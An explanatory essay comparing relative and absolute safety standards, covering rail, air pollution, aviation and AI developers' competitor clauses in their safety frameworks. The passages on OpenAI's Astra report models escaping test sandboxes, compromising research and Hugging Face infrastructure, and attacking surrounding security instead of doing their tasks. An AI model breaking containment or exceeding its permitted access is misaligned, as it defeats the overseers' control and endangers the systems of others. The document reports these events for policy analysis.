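# Relative and absolute safety standards in AI, and how widespread insecurity comes to seem normal

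## What separates a relative safety standard from an absolute one?

A safety standard is a rule for deciding whether a product or an activity is safe enough. An absolute standard, such as a cap on lead in drinking water, sets a limit on harm or risk that stays the same whatever other companies do. A relative standard sets its requirement by comparison, for example with a competitor's product, an earlier version of the same product, or common industry practice.

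The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that develop and deploy AI models still largely decide for themselves which kind of standard to meet. A company with an absolute standard has to improve whenever it exceeds a fixed limit, even if every rival is worse, while a company with a relative standard can stop once it matches its rivals. Where security breaches and product failures are common, a company can match its rivals and still be unsafe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that in conventional risk management, an organisation sets its criterion for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares its findings with that criterion. Whether the criterion is absolute or relative can therefore determine whether the organisation judges a risk acceptable.

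Suppose a company wants to sell an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. (All the figures here are invented.) The company expects 10 million questions a year and estimates that wrong answers will cause 50 serious injuries. Those 50 injuries are the product's absolute risk. If the regulator sets an absolute standard of at most 10 serious injuries a year for a service of this size, the assistant fails. If the regulator sets a relative standard, requiring only that the assistant be no more dangerous than the leading competitor, whose assistant would cause 80 injuries over the same 10 million questions, it passes. An assistant can also meet the absolute standard but fail the relative one, for example if it causes 8 injuries and its competitor causes 5.

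The comparison case is the baseline, and the risk that a product adds to it is the marginal risk. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, write this as a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the baseline

The assistant's marginal risk relative to the competitor is 50 − 80 = −30 injuries a year, so by this measure it makes the world safer. Chen and colleagues treat risk as a list of separate quantities, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, and a product may do better on one and worse on another. They therefore rank one system above another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise they call the two incomparable.

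### Four baselines for AI

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, lists four baselines an AI company might use. Here they are applied to the medicines assistant and its 50 injuries.

| Baseline | Injuries in the comparison case | Marginal risk of the assistant | What a company can detect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
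| Human performance (nurses on a telephone line) | 40 | +10 | Harm from replacing people with a model |
| The world before modern AI (leaflets and web search) | 65 | −15 | The whole change since that date, including many small steps |
| The developer's previous model | 45 | +5 | A new version that is worse than the last one |
| A competitor's model | 80 | −30 | A product worse than what customers can already get |

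The assistant adds risk on two of these measures and reduces it on the other two, so a company that can choose its baseline can often choose its result. Each comparison also leaves something out. Comparing averages hides the fact that every copy of a model may make the same mistake, whereas different nurses make different ones. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can release ten versions, each slightly riskier than the last, without ever recording a large increase in risk. Comparing a product with a competitor's will not reveal faults the two products share.

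The standard in the second row of the table differs from the rest because it is relative in form but close to absolute in effect. If a developer fixes its baseline at, say, 2023 and allows itself a set increase above that level, the limit does not move when a rival weakens its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described the trade-off in a survey of its members' safety policies. A fixed historical standard is consistent and clear, but it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it does not account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. Measuring against whatever is available today avoids both problems but allows "risk creep", in which many small increases, none alarming on its own, add up. At the time of the survey, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to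 judge a model's risk before safeguards, though its policy also had a clause about competitors that applied to the safeguards themselves.

### Why comparisons are easier to make

The best argument for relative standards is that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, a point Williams and colleagues accept even though they are critical of competitor baselines. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability, but it is still possible to compare two models.

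A little algebra makes the point clearer. Take the risk that criminals use a model to carry out some kind of attack, and write it as

R = a × s × h

where *a* is the number of people who try, *s* is the share who succeed with the model's help, and *h* is the harm from each success. For an attack that has never happened, nobody knows *a* or *h* with any confidence. Testers can learn something about *s*, for example by giving volunteers parts of the task with and without the model. If *a* and *h* are the same for two models, they cancel out of the ratio between the two risks, and the testers can say which model is more dangerous and by roughly what factor.

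The marginal risk is a × h × (s<sub>new</sub> − s<sub>baseline</sub>), which still depends on the two unknown quantities, a and h. Without knowing them, a developer can support the claim that its model is no worse than another, but not the claim that its model adds only a small amount of harm. People who argue from marginal risk often start with the first claim and end up asserting the second.

Checking an absolute limit can also take far more test questions than comparing two products. The regulator's limit of 10 injuries in 10 million questions is one per million. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The company would therefore need about 3 million questions without a serious injury to show that the assistant meets the limit. It could compare the assistant with its competitor by asking both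 the same thousand difficult questions, which would be enough to reveal any large difference in how often they give wrong doses.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that absolute thresholds are rarely workable. The true outcome may be unknowable, as when a court cannot learn what a detained defendant would have done on bail. It may also emerge years late. An official might approve a supplier, for example, that is only later found to be fraudulent. Establishing the outcome may take too much expert time, or an organisation may prefer not to collect it. In their worked example, an organisation has two people score each application, and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. The organisation wants to replace one scorer with a language model, but no record exists of which past scores were right. The researchers therefore propose comparing the old and new arrangements on observable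 behaviour, such as whether a system gives the same application the same score twice or changes the score when someone rewords the application.

This works only if the existing arrangement of two human scorers carries a tolerable level of risk, an assumption Chen and colleagues state openly. They also concede that hardly anyone measures such risks. People usually accept an established system's output because it has not yet failed badly, or because they have nothing better.

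Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and two co-authors examined that assumption in their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*. They used the name "bootstrapping" for methods that take the risks a society already lives with as a guide to the risks it should accept from new technology. They acknowledged that present levels of risk result from long adjustment among costs, benefits, regulation and public pressure, and may reflect more experience than a fresh calculation could. But they objected that people who live with a risk may not have accepted it, since they may not have known about it, or may have had no affordable alternative and no power to change it. A method that starts from existing levels carries those failures into every later decision. In the medicines example, 80 injuries a year is just the rate for the competitor's product, and nobody ever decided that it was reasonable.

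### Relative standards in rail and air pollution

Railway regulators have long compared new systems with existing ones, and their rules address Fischhoff's objection fairly directly. European engineers call this principle GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be no more dangerous overall than the existing ones. French law now says "at least equivalent", shortened to GAME.

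Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that makes a significant change to a railway can show that the risks are acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. For a comparison, the older system must have similar functions and work in similar conditions. It must also have proved acceptably safe in use and "still qualify for approval" today. A forty-year-old signalling system that no regulator would now approve therefore cannot serve as the baseline, even if many trains still depend on it.

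The French guidance, from STRMTG, the state service that oversees the safety of metros, tramways and cable cars, is stricter. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) calls for a reference system with at least two years in operation and no accident or near-accident that exposed a safety defect. The company must also account for any improvement in technical rules since the reference system's design. The guide states that equivalence to an unsatisfactory system cannot justify opening a new one. A company also may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a tram striking a pedestrian.

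For automated road vehicles, the French authorities have generally chosen a machine baseline over a human one. The choice extends a rule for tramways. A new tramway takes people out of cars, and since car travel is dangerous, its promoters could use that safety gain to justify building a less safe tramway. STRMTG forbids them to count it, because doing so would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) applies the same exclusion to automated road vehicles. The operator of a driverless shuttle may not count the safety gained by replacing human-driven journeys, and as a rule must compare the shuttle with another automated system. If no suitable reference exists, as with a truly new design, the operator must analyse the risks in detail.

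American air-pollution law adopted relative standards after an absolute one stalled, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) recounts. From 1970, the law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a health-based limit for each toxic pollutant, with "an ample margin of safety". By 1990 the agency had finished limits for only seven pollutants, partly because it could not identify a risk-free concentration for some carcinogens. Congress then listed 189 pollutants in the law and told the agency to begin by basing limits on what the cleanest plants were already achieving.

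EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards for Major Sources of Toxic Air Pollutants* explains that a new plant must match the best-performing similar plant. Existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the top 12% in their category or, if the category is small, the average of the best five. Every eight years the agency reviews whether better technology justifies a tighter limit. It also checks the remaining health risk once, within the first eight years, which keeps an absolute standard as a backstop to the relative one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency must eliminate cancer risks above 1 in 10,000, can leave alone those below 1 in 1,000,000, and has discretion in between.

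### Best, average or worst

The American limits make an industry safer because they compare each company with the best ones. Suppose that five companies each sell an AI assistant that answers 10 million questions about medicines a year, and that the assistants cause 20, 40, 50, 80 and 110 serious injuries a year, or 300 in total. If every company must match the best, the total falls to 100. If every company must match the average of 60, the two worst have to improve, and the total falls to 230 if the other three stay as they are. But if those three save money by letting their safety slip to the average, the total returns to 300. If companies only have to be no worse than the worst, none has to improve, and the total rises to 550 if they all slip to that level.

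Even under the best-performer rule, each company has 20 injuries, twice the regulator's fixed limit of 10. A relative standard can be demanding and still allow more harm than an absolute one, which is a good reason for a later health check like the American one.

The calculation behind a relative standard can also weaken it. A court opinion published by Justia, a legal database, describes how the EPA set limits for hazardous-waste combustors. The agency took the best 12% of plants and identified the control technology at the median plant among them. Although the rule still referred to the best performers, the agency then based the limit on the worst performer using that technology. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the limits in court as a violation of the statute and won.

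### Fixed targets in aircraft and trains

Aircraft certification is the usual example of an absolute standard. *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls for designs in which catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable". European rules attach an approximate number to the phrase. Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training firm, gives it as an average probability of at most 1 in a billion (10<sup>−9</sup>) per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. This means engineers do not expect the failure to occur in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

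The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from an overall goal of less than one accident from system failures per 10 million hours, or 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. A large aircraft is assumed, by convention, to have about 100 separate failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so an equal share for each is 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. Engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of components and the ways in which failures combine, because testing one aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The target does not loosen when another manufacturer's safety record gets worse.

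Railways have fixed targets too, for companies that estimate risk explicitly rather than by comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets them for electrical and electronic systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours. These limits do not cover purely mechanical systems or the railway as a whole, and companies must also use quality procedures to control specification and design faults.

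These targets depend partly on comparison with existing safety levels. Before adopting them, the European Commission had to check that they would at least maintain the current level of railway safety. A member state may demand a stricter target if it needs one to preserve its existing level, and a company may use a less strict one if it can show that the existing level will hold. In practice, an absolute standard may start as a careful, one-time comparison whose result is then kept as a fixed target.

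Even so, these industries are far from the standard of a company that compares itself with its least careful rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline or aircraft maker persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more people. Their nearest parallel is biological research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that several already hold may seem to add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict official oversight. Some AI developers have written a version of this argument about added risk into their own safety policies, with no regulator to approve its use.

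## Do AI developers set their safeguards by what competitors do?

The largest AI developers write most of their safety rules as fixed requirements, but make some of those requirements depend on what competitors do. They publish the rules in safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it will apply. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon until filters reliably block such requests.

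Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI and Anthropic said explicitly that they might lower their own safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones, and only those two explained why. The other four used weaker wording, and Amazon's is so general that it may not refer to competitors' models at all. The remaining seven organisations were Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab.

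### Weaker wording at four companies

| Company and date of framework | What the company compares | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model's capabilities with those of public models that have weaker security | Lower protection against theft of the model |
| Meta, February 2025 | The world with and without "this particular model" | The model stays below the critical threshold if an attack could happen anyway |
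| Microsoft, February 2025 | Its model with currently available tools, including models that anyone can download | A lower estimate of the danger the model adds |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Its model with public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The same, if "existing tools" includes other companies' models |

Google DeepMind comes closest to explicitly allowing its safeguards to depend on what competitors do. Its first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September 2025. The remaining language is narrower and concerns the security levels that protect a model from theft. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a well-guarded model if an equally capable one is easier to get. But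 Google DeepMind also states more broadly that certain safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make their comparison at an earlier stage, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. If the comparison puts a model below that threshold, the stronger safeguards are never required, so the company doesn't have to announce that it is lowering them. Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide a criminal group through the same attack. On a strict reading of Meta's definition, neither model reaches the critical threshold, because the group could always use the other one and so neither is essential. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

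Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A rival's release in 2026 can shrink the advantage that Microsoft measures over "currently available" tools. It cannot change OpenAI's thresholds, though OpenAI's safeguards may still change.

### The conditions in OpenAI's clause

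The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. OpenAI added one in April 2025, in a section headed "Marginal risk". The clause covers models with High capability, which significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and models with Critical capability, which creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

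OpenAI can use the clause if another leading developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. Because building is enough, OpenAI could in principle point to a model that the public cannot yet use.

OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, but it gives no method for doing so. Confirming it is difficult because developers keep some safeguards confidential, and an outsider who tests a model may not detect them all. Developers are sometimes unsure even whether their own models have passed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such safeguards in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold.

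Any change OpenAI makes in response to a rival must stay within the capability area where the rival's safeguards are weak. For example, a rival's poor protection against misuse for cyberattacks would not justify relaxing OpenAI's protection against biological weapons.

OpenAI must also judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. Most of the clause's protective force lies here, and it is also the vaguest part, as OpenAI attaches no number to "meaningfully" and makes the judgement itself. (Whether a company can match a laxer rival and leave total risk unchanged is a dispute of its own.)

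The company must then acknowledge the adjustment publicly. This requirement constrains a company that cares about its reputation, and it would let outsiders see when the clause was in use.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says this is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". But if the rival is very careless, this requirement still allows very weak safeguards. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with an attack, and the rival's stop 20. Filters that stopped 25 would still be more protective than the rival's, and only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would rule out such a large cut.

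OpenAI doesn't need outside approval for any of this. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI also considers competitors' models in its ordinary release decisions, even when it doesn't use the marginal-risk clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capabilities, the associated risks, the safeguards themselves and the "baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not say how much weight the baseline carries, and it is required to announce an adjustment only if it makes one under the marginal-risk clause. A competitor's lax safeguards could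 therefore influence a release decision without OpenAI announcing it.

OpenAI's main requirement, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, also gives no number, which leaves plenty of room for competitors' influence. A critical post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

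In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. The rule makes no exception for what competitors do, and it covers smaller disasters, down to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. On its face, it would still apply if OpenAI used the marginal-risk clause. But OpenAI again decides what risk is acceptable. On the day of publication, OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

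### How Anthropic's exception grew

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. It allowed itself one narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor's work being likely to cause imminent global catastrophe when AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government.

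The second version, from October 2024, no longer required an emergency. Williams and colleagues quote the new wording, which Anthropic kept in its May 2025 revision. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

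In some ways this clause was looser than the one OpenAI wrote six months later. Anthropic could act before the rival had crossed the threshold, without committing to remain more careful than the rival. But Anthropic also promised to press for regulation, and OpenAI's clause includes no such promise.

The largest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic divided its safeguards into those it plans to apply regardless of what others do and more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

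The gap between the two lists is widest for the most dangerous capabilities. For a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team needs to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it calls ASL-3, to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further and make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which is meant to resist theft by states. The recommendation is close to an absolute standard, but Anthropic has not bound itself to meet it.

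Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons from experience. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but the available tests could not show whether they had crossed them, which made it harder to convince others to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company may also be unable to build some of the strongest protections alone. RAND calls its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

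In explaining the change, Anthropic says that its previous policy aimed at acceptable absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That fairly describes the main commitments, but the 2024 clause had already made them depend on other developers. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for GovAI, that this "escape clause" sat in a footnote and made all the commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

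Version 3.0 reversed the policy's starting point. Anthropic previously began with strict requirements and could lower them if competitors were lax. It now begins with lower requirements and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Someone therefore has to show that the conditions for doing more are met, whereas before Anthropic had to justify doing less than its policy required.

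Williams and Freund were somewhat negative about the update at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause. A company that leaves a promise to pause in its policy while planning to rely on the escape clause has a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it is not. Williams and Freund preferred an honest, weaker policy, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. Still, a promise to pause can do some good even if outsiders doubt it, because breaking it is embarrassing. Williams and Freund concede that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would not provoke the same reaction.

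### What Anthropic promises to do about competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix covers the situations in the first three rows of this table, but not the one in the fourth.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon follow | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
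| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to meet or exceed it | Not necessarily |
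| A competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards | Nothing specific | Only if it chooses to |

The third row contains a duty to match better safeguards, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling". It is a relative standard that pushes towards better practice, like the American air-pollution rule that measures plants against the cleanest ones. It is weaker than that rule because Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong and the cost comparable, and promises only to try. Williams and Freund nonetheless welcomed the commitment and encouraged other companies to copy it.

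The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, and Anthropic sets a very high threshold for these. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress runs at double its fastest sustained earlier pace, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if AI normally advances ninefold a year on a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, it would have to advance about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits it has been difficult to put into practice.

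Even above that bar, a single competitor that is close behind and has weak safeguards can release Anthropic from both promises, because Anthropic then no longer has a clear lead and not all competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic therefore makes no firm promise for the situation that prompted it to rewrite its policy. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

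The appendix does not permit Anthropic to weaken existing safeguards, and elsewhere in the policy Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. But a competitor's behaviour can help justify going ahead with a new model. If Anthropic argues that overall risk from AI is high but that its own share is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk is limited. OpenAI's framework has no comparable approval step for its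 own clause.

### OpenAI delays a model

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra is good evidence that fixed thresholds can constrain a developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which no OpenAI model had reached before.

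OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to deploy. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It also extended its monitoring of models during training and testing, which increased the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%.

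OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. Neither criterion refers to what other companies' models can do. In OpenAI's trials, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running it. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test on 20 recent vulnerabilities.

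OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It had already decided that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work by agencies and businesses.

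A company that only wanted to match its competitors would have had little reason to accept these disadvantages. The case is imperfect evidence, though, because OpenAI had just had a serious accident involving its own models, and nobody can say whether the threshold alone would have led to the same pause. The delay also lasted only weeks, and OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were good enough.

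The framework's text was stricter than OpenAI's practice. It called for halting development of any Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards for that level, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before building such a model. On 18 August, eleven days after judging that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI still described the update as future work. By then it had written new security requirements for Astra, and it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. A fixed threshold made OpenAI stop and act, but OpenAI worked out much of what the threshold required after the model had apparently reached it.

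The episode also bears on whether any developer has used its competitor clause. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment under its clause, and in *Path to Astra* it justified the release by the strength of Astra's own safeguards and didn't cite a rival's weaker ones. In July 2026 Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. This means Anthropic rewrote its policy because it expected careless competitors in future.

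### What developers compare in their test results

A framework can contain fixed thresholds while the evidence for a particular release rests on comparisons. The main results OpenAI gave for Astra's safeguards compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disallowed cyber requests refused when users try to get around the safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
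| Share of tests in which the model tried to attack surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task | 56% | 0% |

The first row shows a large improvement, with Astra failing to refuse 8.5% of the requests and its predecessor 41%. But OpenAI gives no minimum refusal rate that Astra had to reach, so the comparison doesn't show whether 8.5% is low enough. That depends on the number of attempts, the harm from each success and OpenAI's other defences, which include automated classifiers that screen for misuse and a team that investigates suspicious accounts after the fact. The second row is easier to interpret in absolute terms, since zero is the best possible result. Its results come from a simulated environment built around the hardest tasks in one hacking test, and the GPT-5.6 Sol result is for the model without its normal safeguards.

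OpenAI thus judged Astra's danger against a fixed threshold and presented its safeguards as an improvement on those of its previous model. Neither comparison uses a competitor as the baseline. Anthropic similarly promises in its policy that its filters will be "at least as robust as" the first ones it used for this purpose. A company that compares itself with its own past cannot blame a rival for a decline, but it may still fall short if attackers improve faster than its filters.

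Direct comparisons between companies may become easier. Williams and colleagues note that developers have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, and OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Shared ratings would help Anthropic find better safeguards to match and help OpenAI confirm that a rival's safeguards were worse, as OpenAI's marginal-risk clause requires.

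### Calls for a shared limit

In public, OpenAI's leaders have begun to speak in absolute terms. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive told the council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that is a limit of zero, far stricter than the company's written promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of every major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now.

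OpenAI has also adopted much of Anthropic's reasoning about competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. According to a summary on the news site ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and it says its own pause hurt its competitive position. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not yet proposed where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

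## Does matching a less careful competitor leave total risk unchanged?

Matching a less careful competitor leaves total risk unchanged only in the narrow case where people who want to misuse a model know about the competitor's, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from having both. Accidents become more common when a company weakens its safeguards, whatever its competitors do. The chance that someone loses control of an AI system usually rises too, though by less if competitors are already very dangerous.

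### The argument for matching

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause and Anthropic's former competitor clause both depend on roughly this argument:

1. A competitor already offers a model as dangerous as ours, with weaker safeguards.
2. Anyone our safeguards turn away can get the same help from the competitor.
3. Our strict safeguards therefore prevent little harm.
4. They also cost us time, money and customers.
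5. We should therefore be free to weaken them, since the world will be about as safe as before.

Williams and colleagues grant that this argument is intuitively reasonable, because a company may fairly ask why it should pay for safeguards that make no appreciable difference. They also accept that safeguards can be slow and expensive to build. But a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and skilled staff, and a company that is ahead of future regulation has more influence over how governments write it.

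### Why a careful developer might not stop alone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, makes a stronger argument, which is about pausing. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a careful developer's pause as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. This reasoning underlies Anthropic's claim that the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused.

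A pause could still be worthwhile if it persuaded governments to act, but Karnofsky doubts it would. He expects a long period in which developers can no longer show that their models are safe but cannot yet convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic, for example, strengthened its protections against weapons misuse as a precaution, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable work that included a large randomised trial. Karnofsky expects a company that paused during such a period to look alarmist. He adds that the leader of a race is in the best position to propose that everyone slow down.

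Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026 when it declined to call for an immediate pause by one company, arguing that such a pause would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that American developers and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

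In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a careful company at the front might also make its competitors safer. It can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and it can compete for staff by behaving well. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also acknowledges that a company has more influence over others when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

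The argument therefore works only if the pull towards safety outweighs the acceleration, and nobody has measured either. The history of safety frameworks offers mixed evidence. About a dozen developers followed Anthropic in publishing one, although the Frontier Model Forum notes that many did so after signing commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also added competitor clauses within about six months of Anthropic broadening its own, so a leader's example may spread exceptions as well as good practice.

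Even if Karnofsky and Amodei are right, their argument is a reason to stay in the race and not a reason to match the least careful competitor. The medicines assistant from the first section makes the difference clear. The company's assistant causes 50 serious injuries per 10 million questions and its competitor's causes 80, and each now answers 10 million questions a year. (The figures are still invented, and the second row assumes that all the company's users move to the competitor.)

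| What the careful company does | Its injuries | The competitor's injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and keeps its safeguards | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Withdraws from the market | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Stays and weakens its safeguards to the competitor's level | 80 | 80 | 160 |

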